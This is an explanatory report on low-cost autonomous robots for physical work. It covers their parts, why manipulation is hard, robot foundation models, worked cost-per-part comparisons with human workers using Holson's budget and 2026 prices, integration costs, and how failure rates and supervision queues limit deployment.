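# Low-Cost Autonomous Robots for Physical Work: Capability Requirements and Timelines

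## What autonomous robots for physical work are

An autonomous robot for physical work is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses its own motions and uses them to handle objects, with no person steering it. Few robots in today's factories do this. Most repeat motions that an engineer programmed in advance, which works well for welding thousands of identical car frames but badly when objects vary in shape and position. Companies and university laboratories are trying to overcome this limitation with robot foundation models, which they train on broad data from many tasks or robots and then adapt to particular jobs. If they succeed, one machine could pack boxes in the morning and plug in cables in the afternoon. Such robots matter economically because they could replace workers' hours in a given task, which is called labour substitution. Whether they do depends on whether they can do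 the job well enough for less than the worker costs.

### Scripted and autonomous robots

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for the field's terms, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A scripted robot runs without human intervention, but it follows a task program rather than acting on what it senses. *World Robotics 2025*, the robot industry's statistical yearbook, defines a task program as a set of instructions for motions and for auxiliary functions, such as closing a gripper (Müller, 2025). *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm from the Japanese maker FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times (Rivière and Denain, 2026). With only its program, an arm would weld the wrong spot if a frame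 arrived two centimetres out of place, so the factory has to make sure every frame arrives in the right position.

A teleoperated robot can respond to whatever lies in front of it because a person watches through its cameras and moves its arms from a distance, but this also means it isn't autonomous. Developers use teleoperation to record training examples and to rescue robots that get stuck. They also use it in demonstrations, where viewers can easily mistake it for autonomy. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), most current uses of humanoids (robots with a human-like upper body, on legs or on wheels) remain specialised and often need a human operator.

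Many machines fall between these cases. A scripted arm with a camera can measure how far a part has shifted and move its programmed grip by the same distance. Stretch, a robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. In a draft of its vocabulary, ISO treats autonomy as a matter of degree that can be judged for a particular application by the quality of the robot's decisions and its independence. It is therefore useful to ask which parts of a job a robot does alone.

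Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). Popa (2026) reported in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* that factories installed 603,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and noted that the federation's members include robot makers. Müller put the average for manufacturing in 2024 at 177 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every 56 people.

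The figure of 5 million is an estimate, because only Japan's robot association reports how many machines are in use. For every other country, the federation adds up installations from the past 12 years, assuming each robot works for exactly 12 years. Müller cites a pilot study from 2000 that suggested an average life closer to 15 years, which would make the true stock larger. Müller also expects some of the newer low-cost robots to last less than five years, which would make it smaller. The total excludes equipment that belongs to one special machine, such as the devices that place components on circuit boards.

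Nobody publishes a count of autonomous robots. The federation sorts robots by mechanical type, country, industry and application, and none of those categories separates a programmed arm from one that chooses its motions. Rivière and Denain judge that the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripted or teleoperated routines. Humanoids would add little to the count. About 7,000 were sold in 2025, and research institutions and companies bought many of those to generate training data, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

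### The parts of a working robot

An industrial arm cannot do any work as its maker supplies it. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, describes it as an incomplete machine that needs a gripper, a welding torch or another tool.

The arm is a chain of rigid segments with a motor at each joint. Most arms have six joints, which is enough to bring a tool to a given point at a given angle. Much recent research uses collaborative robots, or cobots, which are lighter and slower arms for work near people. Across 180 cobot models, Kube and colleagues report a median load of 5.5 kilograms, a reach of 91 centimetres and a positioning accuracy of 0.05 millimetres, less than the width of most human hairs. A mobile base or a pair of legs can carry the arm to the work. Humanoid bodies have an advantage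 in spaces laid out for people, though Rivière and Denain found that they were rarely the best form for industrial tasks.

The gripper or hand at the end of the arm is the part that touches the object. Two parallel fingers are enough to hold a box, and suction cups are enough for a flat parcel. Some grippers have both. The robot acts on information from its sensors. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, cameras and depth sensors locate objects, and force or touch sensors measure how hard the gripper presses.

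A computer then has to turn those readings into motion quickly, so companies usually place it in or near the robot rather than depend on a distant data centre. Kube and colleagues list small NVIDIA computers priced from $229 to $3,499. A top desktop graphics card, the kind researchers often test their models on, has far more computing power but can draw 575 watts, more than twice the peak draw of a median cobot. The computer runs the policy, the trained function that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. In a scripted robot, it runs a task program instead.

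The last part is the station, which includes the table, the conveyor, the fixtures that hold each workpiece in position, and the safety fence. Specialist firms called system integrators buy robots and other equipment and assemble them into a working system for one customer. The integration cost is everything a company spends to make a robot work at one station, apart from the robot itself. Müller calls the supply of integrators "quite often the bottleneck" and notes that the engineering around the robot, such as vision systems and process design, often keeps smaller firms from using robots. Electronics and car makers, which can spread the cost of that engineering over long production runs, accounted for nearly half of the robots installed in 2024.

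A robot's workstation and its policy can substitute for each other. A fixture that holds each part in exactly the same place lets a robot work without having to find the part, but a robot whose policy can find the part wherever it lies doesn't need the fixture. Much of the economic case for autonomy rests on avoiding fixtures, since a factory with small batches and frequent product changes would have to rebuild them repeatedly. Companies can also change the workplace to make the policy's task easier. Warehouse picking, the handling task in which autonomous robots have advanced most, works partly because companies can arrange the warehouse around the robot.

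### Why handling objects is harder than moving around

By February 2026, autonomous robots were delivering meals in several cities, carrying goods through warehouses and inspecting underwater infrastructure. Rivière and Denain, who compiled those cases, found that most tasks involving handling or assembling objects were still being done only in laboratories. They attribute this difference to manipulation tolerating less error than navigation. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without a problem, but if it is off by the same amount when reaching for a glass, it will miss the glass or knock it over.

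Much of the difficulty of manipulation comes from contact. A robot crossing a room tries to touch only the floor, but a robot picking up a glass has to grip it firmly enough that it doesn't slip and gently enough that it doesn't break. A plug that meets its socket at a slight angle jams, and pushing harder makes the jam worse. Contact also makes practice in simulation, one of the cheapest ways to train a robot, less effective, because skills learned there carry over to the real world less reliably for manipulation than for navigation.

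Small tolerances remain difficult even for arms accurate to a twentieth of a millimetre, because that accuracy applies only to the arm's own position. The robot still has to work out from camera images where the socket is, and the plug may have shifted in its grip. Kube and colleagues therefore see control methods, more than mechanics, as a growing limit on the usefulness of cobots. Rivière and Denain describe a laboratory result in which a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with a 100% success rate but took 27 seconds for each.

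Flexible objects are harder to handle than rigid ones because their shape changes. A cable twists and sags as the robot moves it, and a T-shirt can lie in more ways than any training set could cover. Objects also hide one another, and the robot's own hand often blocks the camera's view at the moment of contact. Connecting the cables inside a desktop computer combines all of these difficulties in a cramped metal case, and Rivière and Denain knew of no robot that had attempted the whole job. Robots can overcome these difficulties when the job is narrow enough. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and reports 99% reliability at human speed.

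It has become less clear how much a robot needs a sense of touch. The engineer who devised the Robot Olympics, a set of household challenges for robots, had assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, he said that the company Physical Intelligence had done both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. However, Rivière and Denain report an average success rate of about 52% across the company's Olympic tasks, and the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key. Vision alone can be enough to complete such a task, but it may not be enough to repeat it a thousand times in a row.

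### From written programs to foundation models

Kube and colleagues sort the ways of controlling a robot into levels. At the lowest level, engineers program fixed trajectories. At the second, sensors adjust a few values in the program so that the robot can follow a part that has moved. At the third, a robot learns a single task, and each further task requires new data and training. At the fourth, developers train a foundation model broadly and then fine-tune it, or train it further on examples of one job. Many of these models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which Anthropic, the AI company, describes as policies that map camera images and an instruction directly to arm motions. The top level remains a goal: a robot that takes up a new task from an instruction or a single demonstration, as a new employee might.

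The case for the fourth rung over the third is fairly strong. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the Toyota Research Institute found that a fine-tuned general model matched or beat models trained on single tasks in nearly all tasks. Rivière and Denain, who report the comparison, add that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model. But the jobs that autonomous robots already did commercially were mostly simple, and purpose-built systems worked well for them. Kube and colleagues checked 324 foundation models for manipulation against 149 industrial criteria, using a language model for most of the checking, and found that even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria.

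### Five measures of a robot's work

Rivière and Denain rate each task by cost, speed, reliability and transfer. A robot that does well on one of these measures can still be useless because it does badly on another. Industrial work adds safety as a fifth measure, because unsafe robots are not allowed in the building.

A robot's cost includes far more than its purchase price. A professional cleaner in the United States charges about $175 a visit on average, so a family that has one every week would recover the price of a $20,000 robot in a little over two years, but only if the robot did everything the cleaner did and needed no repairs.

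The usual measure of speed is cycle time, the time a worker or robot takes to complete one unit of a repeated task. Several robots fold towels about five times more slowly than a person. That hardly matters in an empty house, but on a conveyor belt the next parcel arrives whether or not the robot has finished with the last. A robot that works 20 hours a day can do as much as a person on an eight-hour shift even if it is two and a half times slower. But Rivière and Denain put the typical gap at three to ten times, so long hours alone would not close it.

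The basic measure of reliability is the success rate, the share of attempts that end in an acceptable result without human help. Physical Intelligence reports 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% for harder items such as jeans. Failing to fold one shirt in twenty is a small annoyance at home, but in a factory each failure may require an intervention, in which a worker leaves another job to correct or restart the robot.

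Transfer means success with objects, places, tasks or robots not in the training data. For example, a dishwashing robot should not need retraining when its owner buys new pans. Physical Intelligence's robot opened a lockbox and a door with a key, but the company showed no other locks, and the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it was trained on those particular locks. The evidence for transfer is better in laundry, where one of the company's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main obstacle between demonstrations and useful work, and advise against assuming it where nobody has tested it.

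If a child runs into the kitchen while a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil, the robot has to detect the child and respond without spilling the oil, so cutting the power may not be safe. Factories have formal standards for robots that share space with people. Kube and colleagues point out that overcautious safety systems also have a drawback, because a robot that halts whenever someone walks past gets less work done.

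## What an hour of robot work costs, and when it beats a worker

A robot that costs $10 an hour to run is no bargain if it does only a quarter as much as a worker who costs $30. To compare the two, a factory has to know what each finished unit of work costs. For a robot, the formula is:

cost per unit = yearly cost ÷ (hours worked per year × share of that time busy × units per hour)

The yearly cost includes the purchase price and the integration cost, each spread over the years it lasts, plus maintenance, energy, computing and supervisors' pay. The robot is busy for a smaller share of the time when it breaks down or runs out of tasks it can do. Units per hour depend on the cycle time, so a robot that takes 40 seconds per part finishes 90 an hour. A worker's cost per unit is the hourly cost of employing them, including taxes and benefits, divided by the units they finish in an hour.

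Electricity adds little to the hourly cost. Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that a humanoid drawing 0.3 kilowatts uses about three cents of electricity an hour at American prices. Computing could cost much more. Todd allows up to $10 an hour for it at first, assuming that the robot processes about 180,000 tokens (the small pieces of data a language model works on) an hour with what was then OpenAI's most expensive model. A robot that runs its policy on its own computer avoids most of this cost. Even the most expensive of the small computers that Kube and colleagues listed, at $3,499, adds less than 50 cents an hour if it lasts three years on single shifts.

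### Holson's budget for a humanoid

Benjie Holson's *Humanoid Robots* sets out a full cost budget for a humanoid, dating from around 2024. Holson worked on general-purpose robots at Google X for eight years. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he then became director of robotics at Robust.AI, which builds a simpler, non-humanoid robot.

Holson assumes a price of $60,000, which he calls a very low guess, and a life of three years, so the hardware costs $20,000 a year. The robot is sent for service twice a year, at about $2,000 each time for shipping, repairs and a lost week of work. A remote operator earning $50,000 a year rescues stuck robots across a fleet of 50, which adds $1,000 per robot, and on-site staff time adds another $1,000. The total is $26,000 a year.

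The number of robots per operator is one of the more optimistic assumptions. Holson estimates that an operator can watch the camera feeds of up to about five robots and step in when needed. Beyond that, each robot has to detect its own problems and call for help. With only five robots per operator, remote supervision would cost $10,000 per robot instead of $1,000.

The robot's value is the labour it saves. A worker who costs $30 an hour and works six eight-hour shifts a week costs about $75,000 a year. If a robot replaced that worker hour for hour, it would save $49,000 a year after its own costs, before two deductions that Holson makes.

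The smaller deduction, 15%, is for idle time. When a warehouse picker runs out of orders, they restock shelves or fold boxes, but a robot stands still unless someone has trained it to do those tasks too. Holson learned this at an earlier company, Anybots, which wanted to sell remote-controlled security robots. A guard explained that besides looking for intruders, he checked that doors were locked, switched off lights and unplugged the coffee machine. Taking off 15% leaves about $64,000.

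The larger deduction is for speed. In the demonstrations Holson admired, robots were two to four times slower than people at simple tasks and about ten times slower at fiddly ones. After a concentrated effort, his own team at Everyday Robots had got table wiping down to 45 seconds, but a person he timed did a better job in 4.5 seconds. Allowing for two or three years of progress, Holson assumed robots would be three times slower than people. At that speed, each robot does $21,000 worth of work a year and costs $26,000 to run.

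Holson's assumption about speed has held up, since Rivière and Denain still put the typical gap at three to ten times in 2026. His maintenance figure looks low, at about 7% of the robot's price each year. HowToRobot's *Robot price* gives 10–12% of the initial equipment cost as a common figure for yearly running costs, and Todd assumes 33% for maintenance alone. Holson's estimate also omits integration, which can cost more than the robot.

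### A part every 15 seconds

Suppose a worker who costs $30 an hour finishes a part every 15 seconds, or 240 parts an hour at 12.5 cents each. A robot on Holson's budget works the same 2,496 hours a year, so its $26,000 comes to $10.42 an hour. If it takes 40 seconds per part, it makes 90 parts an hour at about 11.6 cents each, slightly less than the worker. But if it is idle 15% of the time, it averages 76.5 parts an hour at about 13.6 cents each, which is more than the worker.

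The same numbers determine how slow the robot can be and still break even. The limit is the worker's hourly cost times the share of time the robot is busy, divided by the robot's hourly cost, which here is $30 × 0.85 ÷ $10.42, or about 2.45. The robot therefore breaks even if it takes about 2.45 times as long as the worker, which is just under 37 seconds a part. In practice it has to be faster, because the customer and the robot company both need a share of the saving.

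The table below starts from this case and changes one thing at a time, each by a factor of two.

| Change | Robot, cents per part | Worker, cents per part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| Robot twice as fast (20 seconds a part) | 6.8 | 12.5 |
| Two shifts a day, with twice the servicing and supervision | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| Half the price ($30,000) | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| Twice the lifetime (six years) | 8.4 | 12.5 |
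| Twice the wage ($60 an hour) | 13.6 | 25.0 |

Speed matters most among the things a robot company can change, and Holson also calls it the biggest lever. Doubling speed halves the whole cost per part, including servicing and supervision, while a lower price or a longer life reduces only the $20,000 a year spent on hardware. There is plenty of room for improvement, because a robot that takes three to ten times as long as a worker would cost between 15 and 51 cents a part. However, extra speed has no value where something else sets the pace, such as when a robot loads a cutting machine that needs a minute for each part.

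How much a second shift saves depends on why the robot is replaced. The table is based on a robot that lasts three years however many hours it runs, which makes sense if its owner replaces it because better models have come out. If its joints last a fixed number of hours instead, two shifts a day will wear it out in 18 months, and the cost per part will stay at 13.6 cents. Holson expects heavier use to shorten a robot's life somewhat, and points out that a robot on two shifts has less time to charge between them.

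Wages affect the comparison as much as speed does, and they depend mostly on where the work is. Holson notes that an office cleaner in Silicon Valley can cost a client more than $70 an hour once taxes, health care, supervisors and the contractor's profit are included. At that rate, the robot in the example could be more than five times slower than the worker and still break even. But employers tend to put labour-intensive work where labour is cheaper. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, estimates the full cost of a worker who moves materials by hand at $24–28 an hour, based on a median American wage of $18.38. At that cost, a worker makes the part for 10 to 12 cents.

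Keeping the robot busy all the time would only bring its cost back down to 11.6 cents, so Holson expected language models to do little for the economics of humanoids. They could help a robot take on odd jobs in quiet periods, but they wouldn't make its hands faster.

Some published estimates are far lower than these. In *Near-zero cost labor*, Seba, Dorr and Libby estimate that a humanoid costs $2–10 an hour from 2025. They divide a lifetime cost of $40,000 to $200,000 by about 20,000 hours, assuming the robot works 7,000 productive hours a year for three years. They don't adjust for robots working more slowly than people. If the same robots worked single shifts, with Holson's figures for idle time and speed (a third of a person's), replacing one hour of a person's work would cost between $19 and $94. The two estimates differ much more in how much work a robot does than in what the robot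 costs.

### What robots cost in 2026

Industrial arms vary widely in price. *The 5 Robot Arm Price Tiers*, by the reseller SVRC, gives approximate 2026 list prices of $45,000 for ABB's GoFa, a cobot that lifts five kilograms, and $80,000 to $95,000 for two versions of KUKA's LBR iiwa, which SVRC recommends for precise assembly. Yaskawa's small MotoMini has sold for less than $20,000, not including a gripper or safety equipment.

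Humanoids now cost from about $4,500 to more than $200,000. The Chinese company Unitree has cut prices the most. Unitree (2026) reported in its draft prospectus that its humanoids sold for an average of 593,400 yuan in 2023, 260,700 in 2024 and 167,600 (about $24,000) in the first nine months of 2025. The first average covers only five robots, while the last covers 3,551. Part of the drop comes from a change in size, because Unitree's only humanoid in 2023 was full-size and the company added the smaller G1 in 2024. The G1 starts at about $12,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*.

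Unitree's shop page lists an even smaller humanoid, the R1, at $4,500. It is 123 centimetres tall and weighs 29 kilograms, and buyers can't develop their own software for this version. A related model, with two arms and a head on a fixed base or a wheeled chassis, is more relevant to bench work and starts at $3,930. CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026) gives its battery life as about an hour and a half, so unless it is plugged in while it works, it would need charging several times a shift.

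Holson thought a $30,000 price was nearly impossible, but Unitree's average price is already lower. If a $24,000 robot could do the job in the example at 40 seconds a part and lasted three years, the work would cost 7.3 cents a part. But few of these machines do such work. Unitree lists research, education, performances and customer service among their uses, and says most humanoids on the market are still in testing.

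Industrial humanoids cost several times as much. UBTech, another Chinese maker, took in 590.3 million yuan from full-size humanoids and related services in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). It sold 921 of them, according to KrASIA's *UBTech's full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026), so revenue averaged about $95,000 per robot. The average for 2025 was about $110,000, based on the sales in Yicai Global's *China's Ubtech Pops After Posting 23-Fold Leap in Annual Humanoid Robot Sales*. The higher price buys a machine that a factory can use for more of the day. UBTech's industrial model, the Walker S2, carries 15 kilograms and changes its own battery in three minutes, according to the company's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*.

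The American company Agility Robotics disclosed its prices for Digit v5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories, when it filed to go public in September 2026. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) describes two options. A customer can buy the robot for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or rent it for $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for deployment. Over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last, buying costs about $400,000 and renting $535,000. Renters pay more but don't own a machine that may break or become obsolete early. Sankar suspects that this has already happened to older robots, because Agility wrote off $2.8 million in 2025. The write-off was most likely on its deployed fleet, although Agility didn't specify in the filing what lost value.

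Sankar, who writes for the venture capital firm Dynamo, calculates that a rented Digit costs about $49 an hour on a single shift five days a week, roughly twice what a warehouse worker costs. The hourly costs are equal when Digit works 300 to 350 hours a month, or about two shifts a day. This assumes Digit works as fast as the person it replaces. At half the speed, it would have to run for about 650 hours a month to break even, which is more than 21 hours a day. At a third of the speed, it would need about 980 hours, more than the 730 hours in a month.

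Today's prices may not cover what the robots cost to make. The one actual sale Sankar found in the filing was of five robots, at $210,000 each, to an investor in Agility. Agility's cost of goods in 2025 was two and a half times its net sales. The company expects the parts for each Digit to cost about $150,000 at launch and far less once it builds thousands a year.

### Integration costs

A director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, quoted in Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?*, gives a rule of thumb that a production-ready system costs four to six times as much as the robot. Lanpdt's *Industrial Robot Integration* implies a multiple of about three to four, since the arm and its controller account for 25–35% of the cost of a robot cell. Installation alone typically costs $18,000 to $60,000. Standard Bots' *how much do robots cost* gives lower multiples, of up to two for cobots and around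 three for larger industrial arms.

All of these companies sell robots or related services, and the systems they describe are mostly scripted. They all report that integration often costs at least as much as the arm, but estimating integration as a multiple of the robot's price becomes misleading as robots get cheaper. A safety scanner costs the same whether it protects people from a $60,000 robot or a $4,000 one. Agility's fee for deploying Digit is only about a tenth of the robot's price, partly because the robot is so expensive. The fee also may not cover changes customers make to their own buildings.

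Adding integration to the worked example changes the result more than most of the assumptions in Holson's budget. Suppose the station costs $60,000, as much as the robot, and also lasts three years. The cost per part rises from 13.6 to 24.1 cents, and the robot would have to make a part every 21 seconds to match the worker's cost per part. If successive robots used the station for the same job for ten years, each part would cost 16.8 cents. If the product changed after a year and the factory had to scrap the station, each part made that year would cost 45 cents. Slow robots add to the integration cost, because a factory that needs three of them to match one worker's output also needs three stations.

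### When a special-purpose machine is cheaper

A general robot also competes with machines that do only one thing. The blog Live in the Future compared the cost of moving a tote, a plastic warehouse bin, with Digit, with workers and with Brightpick, a purpose-built warehouse robot. At $22 an hour, with overtime, a worker costs 80 to 90 cents per tote, and Digit starts to look competitive. But Digit's cost per tote stays far above Brightpick's. This is only one blogger's estimate, but the result is unsurprising, since a machine built for a single job doesn't need legs, hands or the ability to understand instructions.

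The special machine needs a large volume of identical work to pay for its design. It becomes cheaper than the general robot when the number of parts exceeds the difference in set-up cost divided by the difference in cost per part. Suppose an engineering firm charges $300,000 for a machine that makes the part in the example for one cent, and setting up the general robot for the same job costs $10,000. The special machine costs $290,000 more to set up and saves 12.6 cents per part, so it becomes cheaper after about 2.3 million parts.

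The general robot makes about 191,000 parts a year, so 12 of them would take a year to make 2.3 million. A maker of bottle caps or phone chargers easily reaches that volume and should buy the special machine. A firm that makes 50,000 pumps a year makes too few to justify it, and will probably keep using workers unless the general robot gets faster. At 20 seconds a part, the general robot would cost less than the worker, and the special machine would have to make about 5 million parts to break even with the robot.

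In a factory that makes ten products a year in equal runs, the cost of changeover can decide whether a robot is cheaper than a worker. Before changeover, the faster robot saves 5.7 cents per part compared with the worker, or about $2,200 over a run of about 38,000 parts. If new fixtures and programming cost $10,000 per product, as they might with a scripted robot, they add 26 cents to each part, and no plausible increase in speed would make up for that. If they cost $1,000, they add 2.6 cents, and the robot is still cheaper than the worker.

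The main economic case for a general robot is that it can move to another job when a product is discontinued, while a specialized machine may then be worth little. The specialized machine will still usually beat it on any single job with enough volume. Holson's budget understates the value of flexibility because it includes no integration costs, which flexibility would reduce. The only benefit of flexibility it includes is filling idle hours within a shift.

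However, Holson describes how changeover might become cheap. A customer would teleoperate the robot through a new task for a few hours, and the company would fine-tune its model on the recordings. At $30 an hour, those demonstrations would cost no more than a few hundred dollars, leaving most of the $2,200 for training, a new gripper and testing. The changeover would also have to be quick, because if each of the ten took a week, the robot would lose almost a fifth of its working year.

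## How often a robot may fail

The costs so far don't include any failed parts. In the 40-second example, a robot that is never idle makes each part for about 0.9 cents less than the worker, and that saving has to cover the cost of all its failures.

Suppose each failure takes two minutes of a $30-an-hour worker's time, which costs $1. The robot breaks even when:

parts per failure = cost of one failure ÷ saving per part = $1 ÷ $0.00926 ≈ 108

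One failure in 108 parts is a success rate of 99.1%. Each failure also takes two minutes of the robot's time, worth about 35 cents, which tightens the limit to one failure in 145. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that humanoids loading parts at the Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng, at about the speed in this example, succeed more than 98% of the time. That could still mean about one failure every 50 parts, which at $1 per failure would cost about twice the margin.

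A failure that takes up two minutes of one person's time is mild. If the robot works on an assembly line, the people after it may have to wait until it restarts. If it crushes the product, the factory loses the materials and all the work that went into them. The table shows how often the robot may fail at three assumed costs per failure, first for the robot above and then for the faster one from the previous section, which saves 5.7 cents a part even though it is idle 15% of the time. The table doesn't count the robot's own lost time.

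| Cost of one failure | 40 seconds a part, never idle | 20 seconds a part, idle 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $1 (one worker, two minutes) | 1 in 108 | 1 in 18 |
| $11 (ten more workers wait) | 1 in 1,190 | 1 in 193 |
| $21 (a $20 product is ruined) | 1 in 2,270 | 1 in 369 |

A faster robot saves more on each good part, so it can fail about six times as often before failures cancel out the savings. The factory can also reduce the cost of failures. If the next station uses a part every 40 seconds, a tray of three finished parts will keep it running through a two-minute stop, though the tray won't reduce the loss from a crushed product.

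### Success rate, time between interventions and availability

At 40 seconds a part, a robot that fails once in 108 parts runs for 72 minutes between interventions. Its availability is:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

With two-minute repairs, the robot's availability is 72 ÷ 74, or 97.3%. The same robot has a success rate of 99.1% and needs an intervention every 72 minutes. None of these figures can substitute for the others. In a 40-hour week, this robot stops about 32 times for two minutes each, so it needs someone nearby all week. A robot that breaks down once a week for 65 minutes has the same availability but needs a mechanic only once.

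Tommoro Robotics measured the difference in *Habilis-β* (2026). In hour-long runs, a humanoid picked objects out of two bins and dropped them into boxes passing on a conveyor. The team counted an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time on a cycle or an operator had to stop it. With the company's own model, the robot succeeded in 82.7% of its attempts but needed an intervention every 137 seconds. If each intervention took two minutes, the helper would be busy for 52 minutes of every hour. With Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, which Tommoro had fine-tuned in the ordinary way, the robot succeeded in 19.6% of its attempts and needed an intervention every 46 seconds.

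In simulation, Tommoro also trained its model to move faster when it wasn't close to an object. Output rose from about 250 tasks an hour to 573, and the success rate barely changed (77% before, 79% after). But the time between interventions fell from 72 seconds to 39, because the robot still needed help about once in every five or six completed tasks and was completing them faster. The cost of a part depends on failures per part, but the number of people needed to look after the robots depends on failures per hour, so speeding up a robot can lower the cost of a part while increasing the number of people needed.

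Factory customers usually ask about availability. Melonee Wise, who was chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, has argued that 99% isn't good enough for many of them because it means losing about five hours a month, and that they want 99.99%. Losing five hours at 99% implies about 500 scheduled hours a month, or roughly two shifts a day. At 99.99%, the robot could be down for only three minutes a month. If each repair takes two minutes, it would have to run for 333 hours between failures, or about 30,000 parts in the example.

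People are away from their posts for much longer than that. Wise told the Audrow Nash Podcast that workers take at least an hour of breaks in an eight-hour day. But a factory can plan around scheduled breaks, whereas a jammed robot stops the line without warning. Not every customer needs four nines. Tinelli's *Capability vs. Deployability* sets the bar for a deployable robot at 99.5%, which allows one failure in about 600 parts if each repair takes two minutes.

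Long repairs can keep a robot from meeting these targets even if it rarely gets stuck. Holson's budget includes two repairs a year, each lasting a week, which alone limit availability to about 96%. The usual remedy is to keep spares. In a fleet of 26 such robots, an average of one is away for repair at any time, so a customer with one or two extra machines can replace a broken robot in minutes without rushing the repair. The spares add roughly 4–8% to hardware costs.

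### Small errors over many steps

So far each part has counted as one attempt, but handling a part may take many steps, such as finding, gripping, lifting, turning and aligning it. If every step has to work and failures are independent, the success rates multiply. A 20-step job whose steps each succeed 99% of the time succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). For the robot to fail on only one part in 108, each of the 20 steps could fail only about once in 2,150 tries.

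This arithmetic is too harsh on a robot that notices its mistakes. A person who fumbles a screw picks it up and tries again, and nobody records a failure. If a robot may retry each step once, the chance that a step still fails is:

p × (1 − d) + p × d × q

Here p is the chance that the first try fails, d is the share of failures the robot detects and q is the chance that the retry fails too. If the robot detects every failure and its retries are as good as its first tries, the 20-step job succeeds 99.8% of the time instead of 82%. If it misses one failure in ten, the figure drops to 97.8%. Unlimited retries would raise that only to about 98%, so after the first retry, better detection helps more than further attempts.

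The assumption that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first is more doubtful. A pin that was bent on the first try will still be bent on the second, and a policy that misjudged a shiny surface will probably misjudge it again. If half of the retries fail, and the robot still fails to detect one failure in ten, the job succeeds only about 90% of the time. Some errors also make a retry impossible. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes failures in real use as often irreversible, costly and hard to diagnose.

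*Recova* (2026) describes one way to build such a loop. A separate model compares images from four cameras with images from the start of the task. If the robot seems stuck, this monitor chooses a recovery skill, such as putting a fallen object back, and then checks whether the scene is back in order before the task resumes. It allows at most two recoveries in a row, so the robot can't keep repeating one that doesn't work. The robot holds still during some of the checks, which lengthens the cycle.

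*PATCH* (2026) adds an order for seeking help. When its monitor detects a problem, the robot freezes, still holding the object, and recovers by itself if it can. Otherwise another robot within reach helps, and the system calls a person only when no robot can fix the problem. This saves labour only if the monitor is accurate. In the example, one false alarm every 108 parts would use up the whole margin if each alarm took two minutes of a worker's time, even if the robot never made a mistake.

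### How many robots one person can supervise

A remote supervisor can look after many robots if they seldom need help and the help is quick. Sztrik (2001), in *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*, gives the limit for one repairer and a group of identical machines:

most robots = 1 + running time between interventions ÷ length of an intervention

If each robot runs for 72 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one supervisor can handle at most 37 robots (72/2 + 1). Reaching that limit requires each robot to stop just as the supervisor finishes helping the previous one. In practice robots stop at random, so sometimes several wait at once and sometimes the supervisor has nothing to do.

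*A Survey on Queues in Machining System* (Shekhar, Raina and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard model of such a queue. The table applies this model to the robots in the example, with running times and intervention lengths varying randomly around their averages.

| Robots per supervisor | Supervisor busy | Average wait for help | Share of time each robot runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 0.6 minutes | 96.5% |
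| 20 | 53% | 1.8 minutes | 94.9% |
| 30 | 76% | 4.6 minutes | 91.6% |
| 37 | 89% | 8.8 minutes | 87.0% |
| 50 | 99% | 26.5 minutes | 71.6% |

When one operator supervises 37 robots instead of 20, each robot waits almost five times as long for help. With the 50 robots per operator that Holson assumed, each robot would stand still more than a quarter of the time. For that operator to be busy only about half the time, each robot would have to run for about 200 minutes between interventions, which means one failure in 300 parts.

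The queue also affects the break-even rate. The $1 cost per failure assumes that the worker does other useful work between calls. A supervisor paid $30 an hour just to look after 20 robots answers about 16 calls an hour, so each call costs about $1.90. Waits are shorter in larger teams. If two supervisors share 40 robots, the average wait falls from 1.8 minutes to about 0.7, because a robot waits only when both are busy.

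Figures from real robots are still scarce. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed a single robot as it practised four tasks and found that it needed between 21 and 45 seconds of help over runs of 17 to 41 minutes. Ten such robots would be projected to take up 8.5–31% of one operator's time, but this average doesn't show how often two robots would need help at once. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise 12 robots during training. One walks the floor and decides when a robot needs rescuing, and the other only teleoperates. Six robots per person is far fewer than 50, but the floor operator deliberately sets up the situations in which these robots often fail.

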